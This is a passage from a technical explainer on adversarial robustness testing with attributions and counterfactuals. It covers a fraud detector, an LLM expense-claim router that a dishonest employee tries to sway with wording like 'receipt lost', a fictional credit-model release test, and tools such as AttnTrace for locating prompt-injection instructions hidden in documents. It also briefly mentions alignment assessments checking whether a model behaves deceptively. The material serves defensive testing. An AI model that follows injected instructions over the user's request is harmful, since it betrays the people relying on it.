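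They also asked people to compare maps from before and after a perturbation. By their count, 70% of answers agreed with the new measure and 30% with the old one. However, an answer counted for the old measure only if the person preferred the original map. It counted for the new measure if the person found the maps the same, found them different but both relevant, or preferred the altered map, so random answers would also have favoured the new measure.

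How much a small shift matters depends on what the tester wants to know. If the map is supposed to show which object in a photograph the model relies on, a shift of two pixels is harmless. Tabular features don't have neighbours that represent the same thing, so when the attribution moves from the amount to the account's age, the tester will look for a different attack.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, question the idea of stability. Two images may look alike to a person but get very different scores from the model, in which case their explanations should differ. In one of their examples, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the altered images, and noise of 0.06 raised this to 85%. A study that compares explanations across such images partly measures the model's robustness.

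So they compare explanations only between images with similar raw scores for the predicted class, and they train a small image generator for each original to produce these images. On each of three datasets, they tested an accurate network and one whose training they had cut short. An older stability measure ranked the attribution methods differently for the two networks, while the new measure ranked them the same way for both.

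Their definition of a similar score is loose, though. In their examples, the raw score could differ by as much as 5. The definition also ignores the scores of the other classes, so two "similar" images could have quite different margins.

A more important result for a tester from the same study is that SmoothGrad came second for stability but last for fidelity, which measures whether removing features changes the output as much as their attributions suggest. Integrated gradients was less stable but more faithful. A tool that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly stable but give the tester no information.

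### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on two tabular datasets, news articles and photographs.

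For the news articles, they looked at the 11 highest-ranked words. Most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of these words in the same position. This measure is even stricter than the pixel count that Kamath and colleagues criticise. If one method adds a new word at the top of the list, every other word moves down a place and the agreement falls to zero, even though the two lists still share ten of their 11 words.

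Results for photographs depended on the size of the image parts each method scored. The rankings had a correlation of 0.90 for LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole patches, and 0.001 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

On tabular data, much of the disagreement was between two groups of methods. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but methods from different groups disagreed strongly. The first group measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, while the second measures how much each feature contributes to the output, so both may be correct.

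Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend ruling out such differences before interpreting a disagreement. The tester first checks that both methods explain the same output and the same features, then that they use the same baseline and remove features in the same way. The tester then estimates how much of the gap is sampling error and counts only the rest as a real disagreement.

Krishna and colleagues found that practitioners rarely do anything so systematic. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

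Another common response is to trust whatever several methods agree on. *XALIGN* (2026), a tool for comparing explanations visually, treats agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is reliable. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) warns that agreement between two methods cannot establish that either is faithful to the model. On the four-feature fraud detector, for example, integrated gradients, SHAP, occlusion and LIME can all give account age the same misleading score of zero.

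Two explainability tools may also agree on most of the important features but rank them differently. In a study of credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten highest-ranked features, but LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. A tester with time to examine only one feature would have examined a different one depending on the tool.

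### Baselines and sampling noise

Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of an attribution. With an average payment as the baseline, the amount contributes 2 to the fraud score. If the team instead compares the payment with typical large purchases, whose amounts are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the contribution becomes 2 × (1 − 1.5) = −1. The amount now appears to lower the fraud score, although reducing it still helps the fraudster as much as before. Sarpong and Commey cite work on integrated gradients in which switching from a zero baseline to an average one changed the attribution's sign for most features.

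Explanations from LIME and KernelSHAP also vary because these tools query the model on random samples, so two runs on the same input give different numbers. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this noise using a random forest trained to predict income from census records. Patel grouped people's ages into 3, 5 or 10 bands before passing them to the same forest, then compared the resulting change in the attribution for age with the change from rerunning the explanation on the original data.

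KernelSHAP's change was larger than its noise in all six versions of the grouping, while LIME's was larger in only two. Anyone who ran LIME just once before and once after the grouping could easily have mistaken noise for an effect. The forest's decision changed for at most 5.8% of people, yet between 45% and 94% had a large change in SHAP's score for age with no change in the decision. The ranking of the features hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same.

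Patel used the same random seeds before and after the grouping but different seeds to measure the noise, so a change smaller than the measured noise might still be real. When testers compare a model before and after a fix, using the same seeds for both versions cancels much of the noise, and repeating the comparison with several seeds shows whether the difference persists.

A few repeated runs can also show whether a feature's score is reliably high. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) bases a test on the median score over many noisy copies of the input. If the median is no higher than some threshold, each copy has at most an even chance of scoring above that threshold, so the chance that ten out of ten do is at most 1 in 1,024. The same reasoning works for ten runs with different seeds on one unchanged input. Passing the test shows that the score is repeatable, but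 not that it is a good guide to an attack.

### Four checks

The most basic check is to replace the model's weights with random ones and compute the explanation again. If the explanation barely changes, it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, fails this check, while the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients pass. A tester can also retrain the model on shuffled labels and compare the explanations. An explanation method can pass either check and still mislead the tester. For example, integrated gradients would give different numbers for a fraud detector with random weights, but it would still give account age a zero.

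Deleting the top features is a more demanding test. The tester replaces features with a reference value in order of attribution and compares how quickly the score falls with how quickly it falls when features are replaced in random order. Deletion can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Retraining the model after each deletion avoids this problem, but the tester is then testing a new model instead of the one that will be deployed.

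Another weakness of deletion for adversarial testing is that it misses the influence of features already at their average value. On the fraud detector, replacing the amount with its average takes the score from 1.5 to −0.5, and replacing recent transactions takes it to −0.7. Replacing account age does nothing, since it is already average. The deletion test favours the attribution's ranking over the gradient's because the test and the attribution both use the average as their reference value, so both miss account age. The tester should replace features with values the attacker could choose instead of averages.

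Repeating the explanation with new seeds takes little compute. If the ranking changes from run to run, testers should not use it to choose which attack to try first.

The most informative check compares the explanation with measured changes in the output. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called infidelity. For a random change I to the input, it is the average squared gap between the predicted and the actual change in score:

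E[ (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

If the tester randomly moves each feature of the flagged payment up or down by 0.5, the score typically changes by 1.30. Using the gradient as φ predicts every change exactly, because the detector is linear. Using the attributions (2, 0, 0.2, −0.2) gives a typical error of 0.78, almost all of it from account age. If the fraudster cannot change account age and the tester keeps it fixed, the error drops to 0.21. The same attribution can therefore be misleading under one threat model and fairly accurate under another. The accuracy in this example is also partly luck, because the amount is exactly one standard deviation above the baseline, which makes its contribution equal to its slope.

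This check would also expose the problem with the two warning signals. At (1, 1.01), the gradient predicts that lowering the second signal by 0.6 will have no effect, but the score falls by 0.59. The check can reveal gradient masking in the same way. An average over random changes can still miss a rare but very damaging one, so the tester should include perturbations found by direct attacks.

### When someone else supplies the explanation

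*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, such as debugging, the people who produce the explanation and the people who use it want the same thing, while in an adversarial setting their interests conflict. For example, a bank that has refused a loan has little reason to give the applicant an explanation that would help them contest the decision.

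The bank can choose among many defensible explanations without falsifying anything, because it picks the method, its settings and the reference data. In a simple example with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues used SHAP to explain the same prediction twice, comparing the person first with everyone and then with their own group. The change moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other. On a credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

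The bank also picks the model, and models that make the same predictions can have different explanations. A linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes, but their SHAP values could differ considerably even where the predictions matched. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for one model also worked on another that had made the same decision. A developer can even build a model that behaves harmfully but has explanations that look harmless.

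An outside examiner must be able to query the model to check that an explanation fits it. Bordt and colleagues argue that this makes the explanation redundant, since the examiner can test the decisions directly. An examiner who could see the source code and training data would detect crude manipulation, but still could not determine which of several reasonable explanations is correct, because there is no single correct one.

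Explanations can be useful during development even though the developer can also query the model directly. A team can use an attribution to suggest what to try, then run the model to see whether it works. If the suggestion is poor, the team wastes some queries. The danger is that the team will skip an attack entirely because an explanation looks clean.

An outsider who has only the supplier's explanations cannot make that correction. A bank buying a fraud detector is in this position even if it tests the detector before using it. The supplier wants to make the sale, so its attributions are weak evidence of robustness. The bank would do better to ask for query access and run its own attacks on the detector, limited to the changes that fraudsters targeting the bank could make.

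## How far do these tests carry over to large language models?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a developer uses the model to choose between two fixed answers, attributions and counterfactuals work much as they do on the fraud detector. They are harder to use when the output is long, and no attribution can point to a passage that the attacker hasn't written yet.

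### Tokens, meaning and long outputs

The model first turns each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Gradients with respect to the embeddings exist, but an attacker can only replace, delete or add whole tokens.

If an attacker can make only a few of these edits, a tester can sometimes check every possibility. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about a million ways to replace one token. A tester with enough computing time could try them all and prove that no single replacement changes the decision. But there are about 475 billion ways to replace two tokens, and an attacker who can insert a whole page has far more options than anyone could try.

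The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" can reverse the correct answer, while a paraphrase can replace every word without changing it. A threat model for text therefore has to state which facts must stay the same, as well as how many words may change.

Long outputs have no decision boundary unless the tester defines one. For code, the tester can check whether the program passes a set of tests. For a summary or a letter, a person or a second model has to judge whether the result is wrong, and that judgement can be mistaken.

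### Token attribution for a choice between two answers

Suppose a company uses a language model to route expense claims. The prompt contains a rule that every claim without a receipt needs a manual check, the employee's description of the claim, and an instruction to answer only "Review" or "Pay". A dishonest employee without a receipt wants the model to answer "Pay" but controls only the description.

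The model computes a raw score z, called a logit, for every token it could output next, and converts these scores into probabilities. The margin between the two answers is

m = log P(Review | prompt) − log P(Pay | prompt) = z_Review − z_Pay

Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from both logits, so the margin between them doesn't change. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the margin is log 4, or about 1.4. For answers longer than one token, the tester adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it.

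The table shows how the margin might respond to different descriptions.

| Description | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Team dinner in Leeds, no receipt | 1.4 | Review |
| Dinner in Leeds, no receipt | 1.2 | Review |
| Team dinner, no receipt | 1.3 | Review |
| Team dinner in Leeds | −1.1 | Pay |
| Team dinner in Leeds, receipt attached | −2.0 | Pay |
| Team dinner in Leeds, receipt lost | −0.3 | Pay |
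| Team dinner in Leeds, no receipt, agreed with my manager | −0.6 | Pay |

The second, third and fourth rows each omit one part of the original, which is occlusion applied to text. The attributions are 0.2 for "Team", 0.1 for "in Leeds" and 2.5 for "no receipt", so it makes sense for the tester to try other wordings of "no receipt". The model gets one of them, "receipt lost", wrong.

Deletion needs one query per word or phrase. A gradient method needs only one backward pass for all the tokens. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, start from the model's final internal state y, which a matrix W converts into logits. For the token at position t, with embedding x_t, they define

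influence = ‖vᵀJ_t‖₂, where J_t = ∂y/∂x_t

The vector v is the direction in y that the tester cares about. If an attacker could move the token's embedding by a small distance ε, the largest possible shift of y along v would be ε times the influence.

For the expense claim, v can be the row of W for "Review" minus the row for "Pay". A token's influence is then the L2 norm of the margin's gradient for that token. Dividing the margin by this influence gives the same straight-line estimate of the robustness radius as before. If the influence of "no" is 0.7, the estimated radius is 2.

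But this is a distance between embeddings, and there may be no other token that close. To estimate the effect of a real replacement, the tester multiplies the gradient by the difference between the new embedding and the old one. This works for the whole vocabulary without another backward pass. The estimate is less reliable for a change as large as a token swap, so the tester still has to run the model on the most promising replacements.

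Liu and colleagues tested three other choices of v: one for a single word's logit, one for the direction that most changes the whole set of probabilities, and one for the model's confidence. They used six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two tasks, guessing the last word of a passage and translating German into English. In each test, they zeroed the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. The table gives the results for the last-word task, where a more negative number is better.

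| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.42 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.19 | −1.39 | −0.69 |
| Gradient times input | −1.28 | −1.39 | −1.56 |
| Single word's logit | −1.30 | −1.34 | −1.64 |
| Whole set of probabilities | −1.32 | −1.41 | −1.67 |
| Confidence | −1.32 | −1.55 | −1.66 |

All the methods beat random choice, most by a wide margin. The new methods did significantly better than the older ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, though the improvement was often small. Integrated gradients performed best in one combination but was by far the weakest attribution method on Gemma 3 1B. A tester should therefore check a method on the model being tested before relying on it.

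The two methods that ignore the correct word usually did best, even though the test measured that word's probability, so they can help when the tester has no particular answer in mind. However, an attacker would have to use words rather than the zeros used in the test.

For a longer response, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores each prompt token by how much the probability of the entire response falls when the model loses that token's information. The score applies to the response's exact wording, so it can be high even if losing the token would only lead the model to give the same answer in different words.

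### Counterfactual prompts

Four of the edits to the expense claim change the answer to "Pay", but they mean different things to a tester.

- "Receipt attached" makes "Pay" the right answer if there is a receipt. If there isn't, the employee is lying, and the company has to look for the receipt.
- Leaving out "no receipt" removes the fact that the model needs. Retraining the model can't recover it, so the company should get that information from somewhere the employee doesn't control.
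- "Receipt lost" states the same fact in other words. This is an error by the model.
- "Agreed with my manager" adds a claim that the rule gives no weight to. This is also an error.

The attributions led to "receipt lost" but could not have led to "agreed with my manager", because the original description doesn't mention a manager. The same problem arose with the extra gift-wrapped items and the fraud detector. It matters more for large language models, because adding text is often the easiest change for an attacker to make.

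A model can also fail by keeping its answer the same when the task has changed. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) changed the wording of programming tasks for six frontier models and collected 11,853 generated programs. When the edit changed the meaning of the task, for example by swapping a unit or reversing a condition, fewer than half of the models adapted. The others wrote incorrect programs, but the usual measure would count these models as robust because a small edit didn't affect them.

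The same study found that a descriptive function name had a disproportionate effect. Hiding the name lowered the share of programs that passed by up to 20 percentage points, regardless of how much of the prompt remained. A benchmark that varied everything except the name would have overestimated the models' robustness to prompt changes.

So a tester needs edits that should change the answer as well as edits that should not. A model that answers "Review" to every expense claim would be useless, even though no adversary could make it answer "Pay". The tester can expose this by including an edit that should change the answer, such as adding "receipt attached".

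### Counterfactuals that models write about themselves

A tester can also ask the model which edit would change its answer. This takes one request and needs no access to the model's internals. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests how accurate the replies are.

The researchers gave seven models simple prediction tasks about income, house prices and heart disease. Each task had two to four features. The researchers collected each model's prediction for every combination of feature values (1,600 to 1,936 per task), so they knew the exact robustness radius of every input. For each input, they asked the model for a counterfactual, then tested that counterfactual in a new conversation so that the earlier answer could not influence the model's prediction.

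When simply asked for a counterfactual, language models usually made edits that changed the prediction but were much larger than necessary. Edits from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, always changed the prediction, but on average they overshot the nearest counterfactual by 16% of the largest possible distance on the income data, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. To make a house expensive enough to change the prediction, o3 chose the largest house in the data, with the most rooms and floors, 46% of the time.

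When asked for the smallest possible edit, the models often made edits too small to change the prediction. On the income data, the average share of edits that changed it fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. Across all models and tasks, the share that exactly matched a nearest counterfactual rose from 2.89% to 14.9%, but no model exceeded 32% on any task.

These mistakes would distort a robustness test in opposite directions. An edit that goes too far makes the model look more robust than it is. If an edit fell short and the tester accepted it without checking, the tester would record too small a radius.

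Random variation in the model's predictions doesn't explain the failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of the edits that had originally failed did so under every rewording. Predictions varied only for inputs close to the decision boundary. A flip close to the boundary may therefore come from a harmless change in the prompt's wording, so it is worth repeating the query with several wordings before counting the flip as a successful attack.

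Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, reached a more favourable conclusion for larger models. They asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the model's own answer would change. The share of edits that worked correlated with model size (0.87) and rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

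Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The two results may be compatible. The ten models Kalyvas and colleagues tested started at about 1 billion parameters, while the smallest open model in Mayne and colleagues' earlier study had 27 billion, so the earlier study left out the sizes at which models struggle to make a working edit. The earlier study also had a stricter standard. Kalyvas and colleagues measured only how much of the original text remained, because nobody can find the nearest counterfactual among all possible film reviews. All of these models are well behind the best ones now available, and the results may not hold for those.

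Kalyvas and colleagues also measured what share of the edits fell on words that people had marked as evidence for the correct answer. When they first asked the model to name the important words, this share rose, but fewer edits changed the model's answer. The explanations therefore looked more sensible but were less accurate. A high share isn't necessarily what an adversarial tester wants, because an edit that changes the answer is more likely to expose a weakness if it falls on a word that people consider irrelevant.

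Checking an edit takes one query, and the tester can use a failed edit to improve the next one. *iFlip* (2026) does this in a loop, giving the language model feedback after each attempt on how confident the prediction still is, which words have the highest attributions, and what to improve. It balanced the success of its edits against their size better than three earlier methods did. Pointing out the words with high attributions, stopping early, and choosing a suitable number of rounds were among the parts that mattered most.

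### Finding an injected instruction

Many systems give a language model web pages, emails or search results to read. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in this material, and the model follows it instead of the user's request. The attacker may control a whole document, so measuring the attack's distance from an original input makes little sense.

After a model has given a wrong output, attribution can help work out what happened. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) placed an instruction at five random points in documents that averaged 11,214 words, and divided each document into 100-word passages. Each attribution method then selected the five passages it rated most responsible for the output. Precision is the share of those five that contained part of the instruction.

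| Method | Precision | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 8.8 |
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.17 | 192.1 |
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 | 455.9 |
| LIME | 0.72 | 410.7 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Keep one passage at a time | 0.94 | 4.2 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 |

About six of the roughly 113 passages in each document contained part of the instruction, so random guessing would have a precision of about 0.05. The gradient did barely better, although gradient methods had worked well on the much shorter texts used by Liu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result to noise in the gradient, especially over long documents.

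Removing one passage at a time did poorly because removing one of the five copies of the instruction leaves four, and occlusion usually struggles with such redundant features. Keeping only one passage at a time avoids this problem because a single copy works on its own. This method can fail when the attacker splits the instruction across two passages and neither works alone.

AttnTrace uses attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token affects how the model processes a later one. Averaging these weights over a whole passage is unreliable because most tokens carry little information and because several copies of an instruction split the attention between them. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest weights in each passage. It also repeats the calculation on 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the passages, so that fewer copies split the attention each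 time.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that methods based on attention weights had been accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others. Its method, AT2, learns from examples how much to rely on each of the model's attention heads, the parts that compute these weights. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, using AT2 instead of plain attention raised precision from 0.77 to 0.87 on injected instructions, but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.66 when the attacker had planted false information in a collection of articles.

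Wang and colleagues tested their method by removing the five passages it identified and running the model again. With three copies of the instruction in the document, the attack's success rate fell from 77% to 1%. This drop is much stronger evidence than a high score because it shows that the output depended on those passages.

For models whose internals they could not access, such as GPT-5, Wang and colleagues computed the attention weights on Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model. The method still worked, and the attack's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 60% to zero. Since Llama's attention was enough to find the passage, the scores can't be measuring how sensitive GPT-5 itself is to that passage.

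The main test was also fairly easy because each instruction contained the wrong answer the attacker wanted. A plain text search for that answer might have found many of the passages, but the main comparison did not include such a search. In a separate, more realistic example, AttnTrace was run on an 18,350-word research paper with a hidden instruction to reviewers. It gave its highest score to the passage with the instruction and took 36.2 seconds.

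*PromptLocate* (2025) describes two further problems with standard attribution methods. It is hard to choose the score above which a passage counts as suspicious. The scores are also less informative when an injected instruction stops the model from doing the user's task but the model doesn't follow the instruction either. A tester who looked only at successful takeovers would miss these cases.

During development, the team has usually planted the instruction itself and knows where it is, so attribution is more useful for finding which part of the instruction the model acted on, or for explaining failures on real documents where nobody planted anything. As with the expense claim, attribution doesn't predict what a different attacker would write.

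### Attribution through internal features

Token attribution connects the input to the output but leaves out the steps in between. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced some of those steps for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that approximates the original using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. Many of the features represent something a person can name, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. An attribution graph shows which features were active on a given prompt and how much each contributed to the next, from the input tokens to one output token. The graph also has error nodes for what the replacement model failed to reproduce.

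One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", led to "Austin". To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

Such a graph could give a robustness tester a more specific idea of which phrasings to try than a token score could. Suppose the route to "Review" for the expense claim runs through a feature for the word "no", and no feature for missing documents is active. The tester would expect the model to fail to flag "receipt lost", and could try other phrasings that avoid "no". A route through a general feature for missing documents would suggest that such paraphrases are less likely to get past the model.

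The tester would still have to write those phrasings and run them. An attacker can't edit features inside the model, so changing an answer by editing them doesn't prove that any text would have the same effect. Replacing Dallas with Oakland in the prompt does have the same effect as the edit, but for a harmful feature there may be no word that works this way.

The graphs are also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they treat each graph as a hypothesis to test on the original model. Because the graphs are built with the attention patterns fixed, they don't explain why a model attended to the hidden instruction in a prompt injection, which is an important part of the explanation.

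*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, May 2025) announced a library that produces these graphs for popular models with downloadable weights. Teams can therefore try the method if they build on such models, but not if they only send queries to a closed model.

### What developers report

Developers of the largest models publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. For prompt injection, they highlight results from running attacks. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This test limits the number of attempts, not the size of the change to the input.

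More recent summaries are similar. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic uses attribution before release, but the documented purpose is to assess the model's alignment rather than how easily an adversary can manipulate it. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, describes gradient attributions that identify the internal features with a causal effect on the model's behaviour. Anthropic's card for that model places this kind of analysis in its alignment assessment, which covers whether the model itself behaves deceptively or recklessly. In June 2026, Anthropic used interpretability to study whether Mythos 5 internally represented certain destructive actions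 as transgressive. The same summary reported Mythos 5's robustness to prompt injection as a result on Gray Swan's benchmark.

There is little public evidence that developers use token attributions or counterfactual prompts to measure a language model's robustness before release, though they may do so internally. An attack success rate measures robustness more directly, but it doesn't identify the words that caused the remaining failures. A developer could use attribution on those failures to decide what to test next.

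## How is such a test run and reported before release?

In a release test, explanations help a team decide what to try, but only attacks and proofs can show whether the model passes. A team can run the test in eight steps.

1. State the threat model and the perturbation budget.
2. Choose the inputs, including rare cases and cases where a mistake would be expensive.
3. Measure sensitivity and attributions on those inputs.
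4. Search for counterfactuals that the attacker could carry out.
5. Run every suspicious altered input through the real model.
6. Run strong direct attacks, then try to prove that the remaining inputs are safe within the budget.
7. Repair the model, or the system around it.
8. Repeat the test on new inputs.

The team should write down the budget and the pass mark before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose ones that let the model pass. It should also run direct attacks on every input, including those where the explanations suggested no weakness.

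### A fictional credit model

The lender, the model and all the results in this example are fictional. The model is a very small ReLU network that scores applications for personal loans. The lender refuses applications that score above zero and approves the rest automatically. Every feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is

f = 0.8 · amount − 0.6 · income + min(1.5 · spending, 1.5) + missed payments − 2 · max(0, income + term − amount) − 2.3

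Applicants declare their own income and monthly spending, and they choose the loan amount and repayment term. Data on missed payments comes from a credit bureau. Spending stops raising the score once it is one standard deviation above average. The part with the factor −2 lowers the score of people with high incomes who borrow little over a long period. The training data contained only a few such loans, and nearly all the borrowers repaid them.

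The attacker is a fraudster who uses a stolen identity and never intends to repay, so every approval is an error. The fraudster can change the amount, income, spending and term by up to 0.5 each, but cannot change the victim's credit record. The limit of 0.5 reflects a judgement that the lender's staff would probably notice larger changes, such as an income that did not fit the stated job.

The team gives its own attacks full access to the model as a worst case, although a real fraudster would see only the lender's decisions. The threat model should also include what the lender tells applicants. *Machine learning principles*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that more detailed output can make a successful attack more likely. If the lender's refusal letters contain a counterfactual, the team should assume that the fraudster has read it.

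The team uses 400 past applications as inputs, all of which turned out to be fraudulent and are refused by the model. It picks 300 at random, 60 with rare combinations such as a high income and a ten-year term, and 40 with very large loans. Only the random ones can be used to estimate how often an attack would work on ordinary fraudulent applications. The other 100 are meant to find failures that a random sample might miss.

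The lender will release the model only if the test gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of ordinary fraudulent applications are vulnerable within the budget, and if no attack works on the very large loans.

### Testing one application

One refused application has an amount of 1, an average income and term, spending of 2.5 and missed payments of 1. Its score is 1. The attributions below come from integrated gradients, with an average applicant as the baseline. The last column shows the score after the fraudster changes one field by 0.5 in the helpful direction, or in either direction if neither helps.

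| Feature | Attribution | Gradient | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Income | 0 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Spending | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Term | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 1 | Cannot change |

When the team lowers spending by 0.5 and runs the model, the score stays at 1, even though spending has the largest attribution and the fraudster can easily understate it. The score doesn't change because spending is still far above the level at which further increases stop raising it. For an applicant whose spending was only 0.8 above average, the same lie would lower the score by 0.75. The team therefore records that it refuted the suspected weakness for this application, and tests spending separately on the others.

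Next, the team searches for counterfactuals that change at most two fields, since short lists are easier to interpret. The best pair is a smaller amount and a higher income, which lowers the score to 0.3, so the lender still refuses. The straight-line estimate also looks reassuring, because without missed payments the gradient's L1 norm is 1.4, which gives an L∞ radius of 1/1.4 = 0.71, well above the budget.

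A direct attack shows the application is vulnerable after all. If the fraudster lowers the amount, raises the income and lengthens the term, each by 0.5, the score falls to −0.7 and the lender approves the loan. All three changes are needed, because any two leave income + term − amount at or below zero. The true L∞ radius is 0.405.

Even PGD finds this attack only from some starting points. At the original application, the gradient for the term is zero, so PGD changes the amount and the income and then stops improving at a score of 0.3. Half of the random starting points have a longer term than the original, and PGD succeeds from all of these. With 20 random starts, the chance of missing the attack is about one in a million.

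To confirm the result, the team enters the altered application through the lender's ordinary software. They round the amount to whole euros and the term to whole months, because a fraudster could not use an attack that works only on unrounded numbers.

### Repair and the release decision

The table shows how many applications each search got approved. Each new version of the system was tested on 400 new applications, chosen in the same way.

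| System | Search | Random (300) | Rare (60) | Very large loans (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Counterfactuals, up to two fields | 117 | 26 | 9 |
| Original | Direct attack | 168 | 45 | 14 |
| Retrained | Direct attack | 92 | 24 | 8 |
| Retrained, with bank data and staff review | Direct attack | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The direct attack found all 152 weaknesses that the counterfactual search had found, and 75 more. The original model clearly failed, since the attack worked on 56% of the random applications.

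The team first tried adversarial training, then replayed the 227 successful attacks on the retrained model. Only 24 still worked, or 6% of the 400 applications. This made the repair look much better than it was, because a new attack on new applications worked on 124 of them, or 31%.

The lender then changed the system around the model to read income and spending directly from the applicant's bank account, so the fraudster could choose only the amount and the term. For the application above, this would have been enough even without retraining. The amount can fall no lower than 0.5, which contributes 0.4 to the score. Spending contributes 1.5 and missed payments contribute 1. Income + term − amount cannot exceed 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the part with the factor −2 contributes nothing. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.4 + 1.5 + 1 − 2.3 = 0.6, and no allowed change gets the application approved.

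The lender could not meet its conditions with bank data alone, because some refused applications will always score just above zero, and a slightly smaller loan is enough to get them approved. The lender therefore sent applications scoring between −0.5 and 0 to staff instead of approving them automatically. An attacker now had to lower a refused application's score by more than 0.5 to get it approved automatically.

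In the last round, one attack worked, on an application with a high income and a ten-year term. For each of the other 399 applications, a verifier proved that no allowed change would get it approved automatically, which was possible because the network is so small. With a larger model, the verifier would probably leave some cases undecided, and the team should report those separately instead of counting them as passes.

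None of the 300 random applications was vulnerable. If 1% of such applications were vulnerable, a sample of 300 would contain none only 4.9% of the time, so the result just meets the lender's first condition. It would not have done so with even one vulnerable application in the sample. The lender releases the model, but sends every loan with a term over eight years to staff and requires a new test whenever the team retrains it.

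### What the report should contain

A reader of the test report needs to know how hard the team tried to fool the model. For the fictional lender, the main entries might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Budget | L∞ of 0.5 on amount and term; all other fields fixed |
| Access | Weights, gradients and unlimited queries |
| Seeds | 20 random starts per application, with the seed of each |
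| Baseline input | An applicant with average values for every feature |
| Queries | 1,000 gradient computations per application for PGD; 500 model queries for the counterfactual search |
| Failed searches | The counterfactual search found nothing for 248 applications to the original model; PGD later succeeded on 75 of them |
| Untested attacks | Changes above 0.5, false bank data, several applications from the same fraudster |

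Seeds matter because the attack in the worked example succeeds from only half of the random starting points, and the baseline matters because the attributions depend on it. Query counts let readers compare attacks fairly and tell whether a failed search was thorough or just short.

The report should also list the suspicions that the team refuted, with the inputs and budget used to test them. Otherwise, someone who later sees the high attribution for spending may repeat the work or needlessly remove a useful feature.

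Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), says a high-risk system's technical documentation should cover cybersecurity, including the security plan, the people and assets involved, the weaknesses found and the controls against them. AESIA doesn't ask for seeds, query counts or failed searches, but another team would need these to repeat the test or judge a negative result.

The lender decides separately how much of this to publish. NCSC cautions that too much public detail about a model's design, performance and training data can help an attacker. The lender could publish the budget, the types of attack and the success rates, and keep the altered applications and the network's weights internal.

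### Software for the test

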